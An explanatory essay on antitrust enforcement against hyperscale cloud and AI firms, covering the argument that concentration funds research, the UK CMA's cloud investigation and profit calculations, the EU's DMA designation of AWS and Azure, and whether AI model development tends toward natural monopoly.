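# Antitrust enforcement against hyperscale technology firms, and whether concentration in AI should be tolerated for the sake of research

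## Antitrust law, hyperscale firms and the argument from research

Antitrust law, usually called competition law outside the United States, prohibits monopolising markets, colluding with rivals and making mergers that harm competition. Over the past decade, American and European authorities have used it against the largest technology firms. Artificial intelligence has made enforcement more consequential, because several of these firms own the data centres where other companies train and run their AI systems.

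Hyperscale firms, or hyperscalers, run data centres on the largest scale and rent out computing. *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026), using figures from Synergy Research Group, reports that the main three, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, together received 67% of what businesses worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. These firms also spend heavily on research. Some economists, judges and companies think that the high profits of dominant firms pay for research that firms in a competitive market would not do, so breaking up or restraining the dominant firms would harm the public more than it helped.

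### The firms and the AI supply chain

An AI product reaches its user through several markets, which economists usually picture as layers, each depending on the one below. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) count five layers in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements. Corrigan (2025) counts three in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The exact number matters little, but using four layers separates chips from cloud computing, which is useful because different companies lead in each.

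| Layer | What it supplies | Large firms active in it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors for training and running AI models | Nvidia and AMD (design); TSMC (manufacture); Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta (their own designs) |
| Cloud | Rented computing in data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Alibaba, Tencent |
| Foundation models | Large models trained on broad data, on which others build | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent |
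| Applications | The programs that people and businesses use | OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google, Microsoft, Meta, Tencent |

Nvidia dominates the chip layer. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* cites an estimate that Nvidia has over 80% of the market for the graphics processors used in AI. The hyperscalers buy these processors and also design their own chips, which they have typically offered only through their own clouds.

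Google is the clearest case of a firm present in every layer. It designs chips, rents out computing, trains the Gemini models and reaches users through its search engine and the Android phone system. Other firms have also expanded into more layers. Frost and colleagues read the annual filings of the big listed American AI firms and found that in the early 2000s each operated, on average, in two of the study's five layers, and more recently in three to four.

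OpenAI and Anthropic began by building models, and theirs are among the most capable. When Corrigan wrote in 2025, Anthropic relied largely on other companies for computing and distribution, but this is already changing. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud infrastructure companies in the third quarter of 2026. Still, a developer that rents computing from Google or Microsoft is buying an essential input from a company that sells competing models, which is a large part of why antitrust authorities take an interest.

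### What the law forbids

American antitrust law rests mainly on two statutes, the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton Act of 1914. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, such as a pact between rivals to fix prices, so a firm acting alone cannot violate it.

Section 2 forbids a single firm from monopolising a market or attempting to, which the courts have read as a two-part test. The firm must hold monopoly power, which is a high degree of market power (the ability to profitably keep prices above the competitive level, or quality below it). It must also have gained or kept that power by exclusionary conduct, which shuts rivals out by means other than a better or cheaper product. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), usually shortened to *Trinko*, restates the test and excludes growth from a superior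 product, business skill or historical accident. Size alone is therefore lawful, and a company that wins nine-tenths of a market on merit can charge as much as customers will bear without violating Section 2.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids mergers and acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, even if the buyer has done nothing wrong. The US Justice Department is inquiring into Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI models. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes the worry that the deal could tie the developers who use the platform to Nvidia's chips and software.

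The European Union's counterpart to Section 2 is Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. As under Section 2, dominance itself is lawful. But Article 102 lists unfair prices among its abuses, so a European authority can in principle challenge a high price in itself, while an American one must show exclusionary conduct. European cases based on high prices alone are rare.

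Apart from merger review, this law applies only after a firm has broken it, and the authority then has to prove the violation in court. The alternative is to set rules in advance for a whole class of firms. The EU's Digital Markets Act does this by placing ongoing duties on "gatekeepers", the firms it designates as routes to customers that other businesses cannot easily avoid.

Gail Slater, who headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division until early 2026, prefers antitrust enforcement to regulation. In her September 2025 speech *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*, she compared antitrust to a scalpel and regulation to a sledgehammer, arguing that broad early rules narrow the direction of research across an industry and that only established firms can easily afford to comply with them. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*,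 Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue instead that important parts of the AI industry are stable enough to regulate now, and that rules set in advance would probably work better. The slow pace of antitrust cases supports their view. The Justice Department's search case against Google began in 2020 but produced a ruling on remedies only in September 2025, and in the meantime ChatGPT appeared and changed the market.

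### Remedies and rents

When a court finds a violation, it can order two kinds of remedy. A structural remedy changes what the firm owns, through a breakup or a forced sale. One example is the 1980s settlement that separated AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, from its local telephone companies. A behavioural remedy leaves the firm whole but changes how it acts. Microsoft's settlement in the early 2000s, for example, required it to disclose the technical interfaces that other companies' programs needed to run on Windows.

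Either kind of remedy can reduce the money available for research. A breakup may separate a laboratory from the business that pays for it, while a conduct order lets in rivals, who push prices down. Corrigan cautions that after a breakup, the firm's staff, data centres and know-how stay largely in the economy, even if the original company can do less with what it keeps.

Competition erodes rent, which in economics means profit above what is needed to keep capital in the business. Suppose a cloud company has $100 billion of capital in data centres, and its investors could earn 10% a year elsewhere at similar risk. It needs $10 billion of profit a year to keep them. If it makes $18 billion before paying for any research, $8 billion of that is rent.

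If a strong rival then enters and forces the company to cut its prices by 5% on annual sales of $100 billion, the company's profit falls to $13 billion and its rent to $3 billion, assuming it sells the same quantity as before. The lost $5 billion was monopoly or oligopoly rent, which weak competition had made possible. The remaining $3 billion has some other source, perhaps cheaper technology that the rival cannot yet match.

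Rents are harder to identify in real accounts than in an example. The OECD puts Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, above 70%. A margin that high suggests rents, but it still has to cover the cost of designing the chips and a return for investors who backed the company before anyone knew that AI would need its products.

### The argument in four premises

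Set out in full, the argument from research runs as follows.

1. Cloud and AI markets are concentrated, meaning that a few firms account for most of each, and the concentration yields rents.
2. The rents pay for valuable research that nobody would otherwise do.
3. Enforcement would destroy more research than new rivals would add.
4. There is no less costly way to pay for that research.

Therefore the authorities should tolerate the concentration.

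People who make the argument seldom state all four premises, but the conclusion fails if any one of them is false. The first is false if these markets are competitive, because there are then no monopoly rents to protect. One may still want the authorities to hold back, but for a different reason. Barnett (2026), for example, sees little basis for antitrust intervention in generative AI at present, because developers typically deal with several platforms at once and the large platforms compete hard with each other.

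The second premise depends on what a firm does with the money and with any research it funds. The cloud company in the example might pay its extra $5 billion to shareholders, spend it on research it would have done anyway to keep up with competitors, or do the research and leave the results unused. Showalter and Edelson, in *Captured Innovation* (2025), studied IBM, AT&T and Google and concluded that dominant technology firms do invent, often brilliantly, but hold back inventions that threaten their existing business. Those inventions have little value to the public until somebody uses them.

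Suppose, though, that $2 billion of the $5 billion goes into useful research that would otherwise not happen. The third premise then depends on how total research with the rival compares with total research without it. If the company cuts the whole $2 billion after the rival arrives, and the rival spends $3 billion on research, total spending rises. Spending is a crude measure, since two firms may duplicate each other's work, or one may get more from the same budget. Corrigan reports findings that larger firms spend more on research but get less from each dollar, and that they tend to improve existing products while smaller firms try new ones. The third premise is also the hardest to check, because it concerns what would have happened in a market that does not exist.

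Defenders of large firms leave out the fourth premise most often. In the example, customers pay $5 billion more each year so that $2 billion of research gets done. The other $3 billion goes to shareholders, so it isn't wasted, but high prices are a roundabout way to fund a laboratory. If government grants could fund the same research for $2 billion plus the cost of raising the tax, there would be little case for tolerating the high prices.

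### Who holds the argument, and who rejects it

The best-known judicial statement comes from *Trinko*. Verizon controlled the local telephone network in New York, and a federal statute required it to share that network with competitors. A customer of one of those competitors, a law firm, sued, alleging that Verizon had deliberately mishandled rivals' orders. All nine justices ruled for Verizon. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for six of them, said that charging monopoly prices is lawful and is an important part of a free market. He wrote that the chance to charge them attracts able people to business and "induces risk taking that produces innovation and economic growth".

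That passage, now two decades old, is narrower than its reputation suggests. Scalia wrote that the prospect of monopoly profit, "at least for a short period", attracts newcomers. This is a claim about incentives, not a claim that a firm which has been dominant for fifteen years will spend its monopoly profits on research. He cited no evidence for it. He also did not excuse exclusionary conduct, since the next sentence keeps the second half of the Section 2 test. The opinion supports the third premise more directly, by warning that courts which wrongly condemn a firm will discourage the competition that the law exists to protect. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) traces a wider habit of deference to this reasoning, in which judges are slow to question a monopolist's choice of whom to do business with.

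A recent and much less guarded version of the argument comes from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* (Jamison, 2026) argues that critics of large firms have cause and effect backwards. Following the economist Joseph Schumpeter, Jamison holds that firms innovate to reshape markets, so today's concentration results from yesterday's inventions. He says mergers in hard drives and cloud computing have often coincided with more research or better results, and that technology acquired by the largest firms often becomes more widely used and cited afterwards. Some studies of drug-company mergers find a fall in research, but he says the fall disappears once researchers allow for the firms' reasons for merging. He concludes that anyone who wants to block a deal should carry the burden of proof.

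Jamison names none of these studies, so his summary is hard to check. The evidence also does not fully support his title. Evidence that mergers do not reduce research gives some reason to doubt that enforcement against mergers helps, but it does not show that rents pay for research. Jamison does not discuss whether anything else could pay for it. His article is best taken as support for part of the third premise.

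Slater (2025), in *Unleashing Innovation the American Way*, starts from the opposite assumption, that firms innovate because rivals press them. She credits much of Silicon Valley's later growth to antitrust settlements with AT&T and Microsoft, including a 1956 order that opened the patents of AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs. Slater is an enforcer who chose these examples to make a point, and the growth of new firms after a settlement does not prove that the settlement caused it. She is also tentative about Microsoft, saying only what it "might" have done without restraint.

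After leaving office, she returned to the subject in *Keep AI Open*, an essay for the magazine *Commonplace* whose opening Welborn (2026) reprinted. She wrote that antitrust should not pick winners or slow technology down, but "preserve the conditions under which that progress remains possible". Her main concern is whether newcomers can get what they need. Bologa quotes one of her examples, in which "a dominant cloud provider privileges its own AI products" through pricing, bundling or preferential access to computing.

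Slater and Jamison disagree less than the titles suggest. Slater wants quiet case-by-case analysis and no general policy against large AI firms, and in a Section 2 case the government already has to prove its claim, as Jamison wants. They disagree about mergers. American courts have long presumed that a merger that greatly increases concentration is unlawful unless the firms show otherwise. Jamison would reverse that presumption in the industry where Slater thinks newcomers most need protection.

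## How concentration is measured, and the dispute over cloud computing

The first premise of the argument from research is that a few firms account for most of the cloud and AI markets and earn rents as a result. Economists check concentration with sales figures and rents with profits. Cloud computing is a good market for checking both because Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated it and published many of its calculations. The European Commission reached its own decision on the two largest providers in December 2026.

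### Market shares and the HHI

A firm's market share is its percentage of all sales in a market, usually counted by revenue. To describe a whole market in one number, authorities use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared shares of all the firms:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first firm's share in per cent, s₂ the second firm's, and so on for all n firms. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while a hundred firms with equal shares score 100. Squaring gives proportionately more weight to larger shares, according to the CMA's *Appendix D*. For example, four firms with 25% each score 2,500, but one firm with 40% and three with 20% each score 2,800. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture. A market with a score of 2,800 is about as concentrated as one with three and a half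 equal firms.

A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the two firms' market shares, so a merger between firms with 10% and 5% adds 100 points. The index is therefore convenient for merger review, where authorities look at both its level and the increase. The cloud dispute does not involve a merger, so the HHI only describes how concentrated the market is.

### What counts as the market

A firm's market share depends on which products and places are counted in the total. Amazon's share of rented computing is much larger than its share of all computing, which includes the servers that companies own and run themselves. Firms under investigation tend to argue for a broad definition of the market, while their accusers tend to argue for a narrow one.

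The standard way to define a market is the hypothetical monopolist test. An authority starts with a narrow group of products, such as rented data storage and processing, and imagines that one company controls all of it. The authority then asks whether that company could profitably raise the price by a small but lasting amount, commonly 5%. If the increase would be unprofitable because too many customers would leave, the authority adds the products they would switch to and repeats the test. The market is the smallest group of products for which the increase would be profitable.

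Suppose the imagined company charges £100 for a unit that costs £30 to supply, so it makes £70 on each. If it raises the price by 5%, it makes £75 on each unit it still sells. The rise is profitable only if the company keeps more than 70/75 of its sales, which means losing less than about 6.7% of them. If it had made only £25 on each unit before the rise, the limit would be about 16.7%. A high margin therefore makes each lost sale more costly and, other things equal, widens the market. But a firm can usually charge a high margin only because its customers are reluctant to leave, so a price rise often drives fewer of them away.

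The test can also mislead when a firm already has monopoly power. Such a firm has probably pushed its price about as high as customers will bear, so a further rise would drive many of them to poor substitutes. An authority might then conclude that those substitutes had been keeping the price down. Economists call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the US Supreme Court decided that du Pont's cellophane competed with flexible wrapping materials in general.

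The CMA's final decision, *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), treats infrastructure services (raw processing, storage and networking) and platform services (tools for building and running applications) as separate markets. Many software companies sell platform services but run them on rented infrastructure, so the CMA thought these companies did little to restrain infrastructure prices. It defined both markets as covering the UK and the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

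### Cloud shares worldwide and in Europe

*AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) gives worldwide shares of about 28% for Amazon Web Services (AWS), 21% for Microsoft's Azure and 14% for Google Cloud. Their total, 63%, is a little below the 67% that Synergy found for the second quarter of 2026, so the figures are accurate to within a few points. The table compares them with the CMA's shares for 2024, which the authority published as ranges because the exact figures are confidential. The last column gives the sum of the squared shares for these three firms alone.

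| Market | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | HHI points from the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services, worldwide | 28% | 21% | 14% | 1,421 |
| Infrastructure services, UK and EEA | 30–40% | 30–40% | 5–10% | 1,825–3,300 |
| Platform services, UK and EEA | 10–20% | 20–30% | 5–10% | 525–1,400 |

Worldwide, the three contribute 784 + 441 + 196 = 1,421 points. The other providers have 37% of the market, but squaring makes small shares count for little. If none of them has more than 4%, together they add at most 148 points. The worldwide market would then be about as concentrated as one with six or seven equal firms, which most people would call moderate.

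For cloud infrastructure in the UK and EEA, the midpoints of the market-share ranges give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 2,500, the same as a market split equally among four firms. The CMA calls this market highly concentrated. Platform services in the same countries appear much less concentrated, although the same three companies lead.

Amazon and Microsoft had 60–80% of combined UK revenue from infrastructure and platform services, according to the CMA's *Appendix E*, against 49% in Kirkwood's worldwide figures. Part of the gap arises because the worldwide total includes spending in China, where Alibaba and Tencent are large. Their business there gives a British hospital little extra choice about where to keep its records. The two sets of figures may also not cover quite the same services.

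Which market to measure depends on the question. The narrower shares are more informative about what British customers pay, but worldwide shares may be more informative about whether Amazon faces enough rivals in research, because a laboratory in one country can overtake one in another.

### Measuring rent from profits

A large market share does not prove that a firm earns rent. Two companies could split a market and still compete so hard that neither makes more than it needs to stay in business. Economists therefore also look at profits, using two main measures.

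One measure is the price-cost margin, (P − c)/P, where P is the price and c is the cost of supplying one more unit. In a textbook competitive market, rivals push the price down to c and the margin falls to zero. Cloud computing cannot work like this, because most of a provider's costs are data centres and engineers, which it pays for before it serves anyone. Its price has to stay well above c to recover those costs.

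Company accounts seldom show c, so the nearest substitute is the gross margin. Between the 2020 and 2024 financial years, Microsoft's broad cloud business had a gross margin of 67–72%, while the CMA estimated a margin of 25–52% for the French provider OVHcloud. The gap is suggestive, but the two companies sell different services and bear different risks. For that reason, the CMA prefers to judge profits by return on capital when it can calculate it.

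Return on capital is a year's profit before interest and tax, divided by the capital used to earn it. The benchmark is the cost of capital, which is the return that lenders and shareholders expect for the risk they take. The cloud company imagined earlier had a return of 18% against a cost of 10%. A gap like this means little in a single year, but if it lasts, new firms should enter or existing ones expand, and prices should fall until the gap closes. If that does not happen, something may be keeping rivals out.

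The CMA put the pre-tax cost of capital for large cloud businesses at 10–14%. It calculated AWS's return in several ways, two of which appear below. The lower figure is profit divided by all of AWS's reported assets, with no deduction for short-term debts, so it probably understates the true return.

| AWS | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit before interest and tax ($ billion) | 14 | 19 | 23 | 25 | 40 |
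| The same, as a share of revenue | 30% | 30% | 29% | 27% | 37% |
| Return on assets less estimated short-term debts | 37% | 37% | 32% | 28% | 30% |
| Return on total assets | 28% | 29% | 26% | 23% | 26% |

Even the lower return is well above 14% in every year. Microsoft does not calculate a profit for Azure, so the CMA estimated one by assigning Azure a portion of the costs of the larger business unit that contains it. On that basis, Azure returned more than 20% in each of the three financial years to 2024. The larger unit, which also sells Windows Server and database software, returned more than 45%.

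These figures put Amazon's rent from AWS at roughly $18 billion in 2024. A profit of $40 billion at a 26% return implies about $154 billion of assets, and at the top of the CMA's range, investors would need 14% of that, or roughly $22 billion. The estimate matters for the argument from research because the table shows AWS's profit after research costs. Amazon could in principle have lost the whole $18 billion and still covered AWS's research and satisfied its investors. It might have cut the research anyway, however, and some of the money may have paid for research elsewhere in the company.

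Amazon and Microsoft disputed the calculation. AWS said that its capital should include its brand, goodwill and other intangible assets. The CMA replied that it would count such an asset only if the company had spent money on it beyond its ordinary running costs and could identify it separately, and that AWS had not provided the evidence. AWS has a point in principle, because accountants usually treat research as a cost of the year in which it takes place. The know-how of a research-heavy company therefore hardly appears in its capital, and its return looks too high. But to bring AWS's 2024 return down to 14%, the missing assets would have to be worth more than $130 billion, nearly as much as everything on its books. Properly treating research as an investment would also raise a growing company's profit figure, so the missing assets would probably have to be worth even more.

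Microsoft argued that the CMA's estimate of the cost of capital was too low. Investors demand a higher return from a share that swings strongly with the stock market, but Microsoft and Amazon make up about a tenth of the index used to represent the market, which may distort the comparison. The CMA checked its estimate against the companies' internal figures and calculated a separate range for each company. The range for AWS was 9.7–14.6%, which differed too little from the original estimate to matter.

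Microsoft also wanted the CMA to count its early investments in Azure at full cost. The CMA refused because that equipment had worn out before the period it studied, and had earned its own returns at the time. This answers the accounting point better than the economic one, because some of today's profit is a reward for building a cloud business when nobody knew whether it would work, and the data leave out the companies that tried and failed. Still, AWS opened in 2006, and its return has been above 20% every year since 2016. It is hard to see why a reward for early risk should last so long if rivals can enter freely.

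Market share and profits can give different impressions of a firm's strength. Google Cloud is the third largest provider, yet it lost money every year until 2023 because it was spending heavily to catch up. Amazon's share of infrastructure in the UK and EEA has fallen since 2020, while its profit as a percentage of revenue has risen. Two measures of profit can also move in opposite directions. Between 2020 and 2024, AWS's operating margin rose from 30% to 37%, but its return on capital fell because it added data centres faster than sales.

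On this evidence, the first premise holds for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, at least up to 2024. Heavy investment in AI since then may have changed this, because a new data centre adds to a company's capital immediately but to its profits only later.

### The CMA's decision of July 2025

British law lets the CMA investigate a whole market without accusing any firm of breaking the law. If it finds features of the market that have an "adverse effect on competition", it can impose or recommend remedies. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and their spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020. After looking at providers' capacity and where new customers were going, the CMA expected the two leaders to keep their positions despite this growth.

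Fewer than 1% of customers change provider in a year. This could mean they are satisfied, and customers did tell the CMA that they valued the quality and new products on offer. But the CMA also found two obstacles that would keep dissatisfied customers in place. The first is egress fees, which providers charge customers for moving data to another provider. These affect small customers and those that store a lot of data most. The second is that the services differ technically. A program written around one provider's database and security tools may need rewriting before it runs on another's, and staff trained on one system have to learn the other. Using several providers at once is more common than switching, but even large customers generally keep most of their spending with one.

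The third finding concerns only Microsoft, which sells software that many companies cannot easily do without, including Windows Server and the SQL Server database. Customers can run these programs on Azure or on a rival's cloud. The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charged Amazon and Google more for the software than it charged its own cloud customers. If an Azure customer paid £100 for a program and Google paid £110, for example, Google would have a £10 cost disadvantage however cheaply it ran its data centres. Microsoft also withheld some products from the two rivals and, in most cases, did not let customers transfer licences they already owned to those clouds.

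Customers used some of these programs far more on Azure than on the other clouds, and the CMA thought licensing was at least part of the reason. It concluded that Microsoft was partially foreclosing its two main competitors, which means using their access to an input to weaken them without shutting them out completely. Of the CMA's three findings, this one most resembles an ordinary antitrust complaint because it concerns how a firm treats its rivals, whereas egress fees and technical differences could arise without anyone intending harm.

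The CMA decided that discounts for customers who commit to a level of spending were not harming competition, since rivals could profitably match them. It reached the same view, for the time being, of the free credits that large providers give out. It calculated that if prices were 5% higher than in a well-functioning market, British customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year. This figure illustrates the stakes and is not an estimate of the actual overcharge. Some cloud prices had risen in recent years and others had fallen.

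Both companies rejected the conclusions (ITPro, *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report*). In its reply to the provisional version, AWS (2025) had called cloud computing "one of the most competitive, well-functioning, and fast-growing sectors" of the British economy and objected to remedies that would bind only two companies. The International Center for Law and Economics, an American research group, argued in its response that shares and HHI figures are at best a starting point and do not by themselves show harm to customers. That is correct, but it is a weaker criticism of the CMA's case because the CMA also relied on ten years of returns, customers' behaviour and Microsoft's price lists.

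Amazon's position makes it awkward to defend the company with the argument from research, because a defender cannot both deny that Amazon earns rents and praise the research those rents fund.

### Voluntary steps in place of designation

The inquiry group recommended that the CMA's board consider using its powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 to give Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" (SMS) in cloud services. The group did not impose remedies itself. SMS is the British counterpart of the EU's gatekeeper status. Once a firm has it, the CMA can write conduct rules specific to that firm and revise them as the market changes.

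The board decided otherwise in March 2026. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) explains that the board chose not to open SMS investigations into cloud services for now, because Amazon and Microsoft had offered to act voluntarily. Both agreed to drop egress fees for British customers who switch, over a period of at least 180 days, even if the customer moves only one service. They also agreed to lower the fees for customers who use several clouds at once, and to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. The CMA acknowledged that it did not yet know how much these steps would help, and planned to review progress after six months.

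Two law firms disagreed about the choice. Macfarlanes called it a surprise and asked whether the CMA was making too little use of its new powers. Steptoe thought negotiated promises suited a market with several large suppliers and no monopolist. The promises deal directly with egress fees, and customers can rely on them because Amazon and Microsoft are writing them into contracts. They do much less about the cost of rewriting software, which may be the larger obstacle for a company with complicated systems.

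The CMA found no material progress on licensing and opened a strategic market status (SMS) investigation into Microsoft's business software. In October 2026 it proposed to designate the company. The News International's *UK regulator targets Microsoft’s business software over competition concerns* (2026) lists bundling, high switching costs and cloud licensing among the practices at issue. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026). If the CMA designates Microsoft, it will be able to set rules on what the company charges rival clouds, and so address the strongest part of the cloud case through the business software market.

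### The EU's designation of AWS and Azure

The European Commission's approach is more formal. Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a firm must notify the Commission when it meets certain thresholds, which Kirkwood lists. It must have had annual turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last financial year. Its service must also have at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The user numbers must hold for three years, as a sign that the firm's position is durable.

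Amazon and Microsoft easily meet the DMA's size requirements, but their cloud services missed the threshold for number of users, even though the DMA names cloud computing as a service it covers. Cloud providers mostly sell to other businesses under contract. When a bank runs its app on AWS, Amazon's customer is the bank, and the millions of people who check their balances have no account with Amazon. It is hard to say how many of them are AWS users, or how Amazon would count them.

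The DMA lets the Commission designate a firm below the thresholds after a market investigation. The Commission must then show that the firm has a significant impact on the EU market, that its service is an important gateway between businesses and end users, and that its position is entrenched, all of which it could presume if the firm met the thresholds. Kirkwood lists the evidence the Commission can weigh, which includes the firm's size, lock-in, switching costs, data advantages and presence in neighbouring markets.

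The European Commission opened investigations into AWS and Azure in November 2025 and designated both under the Digital Markets Act on 8 December 2026, making them the first cloud services to come under the Act. *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* bases the decision on the companies' leading position over nearly two decades and on proprietary features that make it hard for businesses to leave. It adds that the companies' large investments in AI services are reinforcing this dependence. The findings on switching closely resemble the CMA's, although the two authorities apply different legal tests.

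Amazon and Microsoft have until early June 2027 to comply, and Kirkwood identifies two duties that clearly apply. The first bars a gatekeeper from restricting users' ability to switch between software services they reach through its platform, which could stop a provider from tying its own software to its cloud. The second requires a gatekeeper to let users move their data out continuously and in real time. The Commission can fine a firm that does not comply up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

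Apart from those two duties, few of the Act's rules suit cloud services, Kirkwood notes, because legislators wrote most of them for other kinds of platform. The Commission has doubts too, and a third investigation, into whether the DMA can deal with cloud computing properly, is still running. The duty on data also overlaps with another EU law, the Data Act, which cuts egress fees for switching to zero in January 2027, according to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*. The Data Act applies to smaller providers too, so some of the benefit to customers would have come without any designation.

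The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, objects to the designation altogether. It argues that companies do not depend on cloud services to reach European consumers, and that the Commission should deal with any specific abuse under Article 102. The argument has some merit. An app store can block a developer from reaching its customers, whereas a bank's customers reach its app over the internet and may never learn whose data centre it runs in. The bank's problem is that leaving its cloud provider would be slow and expensive. But the EU's legislators put cloud computing on the DMA's list, so the Chamber is partly objecting to the law itself. A case under Article 102 would also take years and apply only to the conduct it examined.

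Amazon says it will challenge the decision in court, while Microsoft complains that the regulators ignored the growing power of Google Cloud (Foo, 2026, *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules*). Google's growth is the best evidence that the leaders can be challenged. Its cloud business went from an operating loss of 74% of revenue in 2018 to a profit of 14% in 2024, and its market share in the UK and EEA has grown since 2020. But by the accounting Google used at the time, the business lost about $12 billion between 2020 and 2022 alone, which few companies could have afforded without a very profitable business elsewhere.

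Newer providers can now grow large quickly, as Anthropic's entry into Synergy's top ten in the third quarter of 2026 shows. How far they restrain Amazon and Microsoft depends on what they offer. In 2025 the CMA found that renting AI processors was no substitute for ordinary cloud infrastructure, and that the customers were few, mainly AI developers. A provider that serves those developers can therefore take a large share of worldwide spending without offering an alternative to a retailer that needs ordinary cloud infrastructure to run its payroll.

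AI may do more for competition by making it easier to switch cloud providers. The CMA expects coding agents, AI systems that write and revise software, to reduce the engineering work of switching, "at least to a degree". If they can cheaply rewrite a company's programs for another cloud, the technical obstacle to switching, which the voluntary promises hardly address, will matter much less, and the leading providers will probably lose some of their rent.

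## How concentrated AI model development is

The CMA could assess Amazon's cloud profits over a ten-year period, but the market for foundation models is much younger, and the specialist developers were still losing money in early 2026. Economists and lawyers therefore argue less about developers' current profits than about whether one firm will come to dominate. Much of the dispute is about whether the market for AI models is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it at lower cost than several can.

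### What makes a natural monopoly

A market is a natural monopoly if C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of producing a given quantity and Q₁ and Q₂ are any two quantities that add up to Q. Water supply is an example, because a second network of pipes would cost as much as the first and deliver no more water.

Suppose that training an AI model costs $1 billion and serving each user costs $10 a year. With 100 million users, one firm would spend $2 billion in the first year, while two firms that each trained a model would spend $3 billion. With a billion users, the totals would be $11 billion and $12 billion. One firm is cheaper in both cases, but the second model adds 50% to the total cost in the small market and only 9% in the large one. Customers would probably accept the extra 9% if competition lowered prices or gave them a better product. Whether one firm's cost advantage matters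 in practice depends on how large the training cost is compared with the market.

A natural monopoly would support the first premise of the argument from research, since the surviving firm could earn rents for a long time. It would also make a breakup less attractive, because the new firms would duplicate costs and one might soon dominate again.

### The case that the market will tip

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, did not think the market was a monopoly at the time. Sixteen laboratories had built better models than the original GPT-4, the OpenAI model that led the field in 2023, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models. But they pointed out that internet platforms had also started with many entrants and years of losses, before most gave up and the survivors earned monopoly rents.

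Korinek and Vipra expect a repeat mainly because of the cost of training. They cite estimates that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and that spending on computing for the leading models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. If that rate continued, the equivalent model in 2026 would cost nearly $4 billion. A market of fixed size could then support fewer and fewer developers, which they call "a growing force towards natural monopoly". A single model can also write code, plan holidays and edit text, so its owner can spread the training cost over many kinds of customer.

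Other inputs are scarce too. Researchers prefer to work where there is plenty of computing power, so a new firm has to pay them extra to move. Large technology companies hold emails, videos and search records that others cannot train on. A developer with more users also collects more conversations, which it can use to improve its model and attract more users. Korinek and Vipra thought this feedback loop was real but not the main source of improvement in models.

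Narechania and Sitaraman add that a company that controls the chips or cloud computing AI developers rely on can limit how many of them survive. They warn that waiting to regulate would give the leading firms time to entrench themselves economically and politically.

Korinek and Vipra left open whether the market would grow faster than the cost of training, and so far it has. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. These figures are for revenue, not profit, and no market can keep growing that fast, but they suggest there is more room for several developers than there was in 2023.

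### The case that rivals can keep up

Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply to each part of this argument in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. They compare GPT-5's estimated training cost of $1 billion with the $13 billion or more in revenue that OpenAI expected in 2025, and with the perhaps $5 billion cost of answering users' requests. On these estimates, training would cost less than a tenth of revenue, a small fixed cost by the standards of a railway or an electricity grid.

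The comparison is too favourable, because a developer has to start on its next model almost immediately after training one, and it also pays for many experiments that never become products. Goldstein and Salib attribute the industry's losses to this spending on research and growth. But a firm that wants to stay among the leaders can hardly avoid such spending, so competing costs much more than a single training run.

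Their more important claim is that a firm can cheaply match the best model if it waits about six months. They cite research by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimating that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a rival that waits six months would still pay around $600 million to match a $1 billion model, and one that waits two years would pay $125 million. Better methods alone therefore make imitation cheap only after a year or two.

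The rival can save more by accepting a slightly worse model. Performance rises slowly with the computing power used in training, following a power law. If performance rose with the tenth root of computing power, for example, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would get 79% of the leader's performance. Whether that is enough depends on the task. A cheap model may be good enough to sort emails, while a company that wants an AI agent to rewrite its payroll software may pay a lot for the last few per cent.

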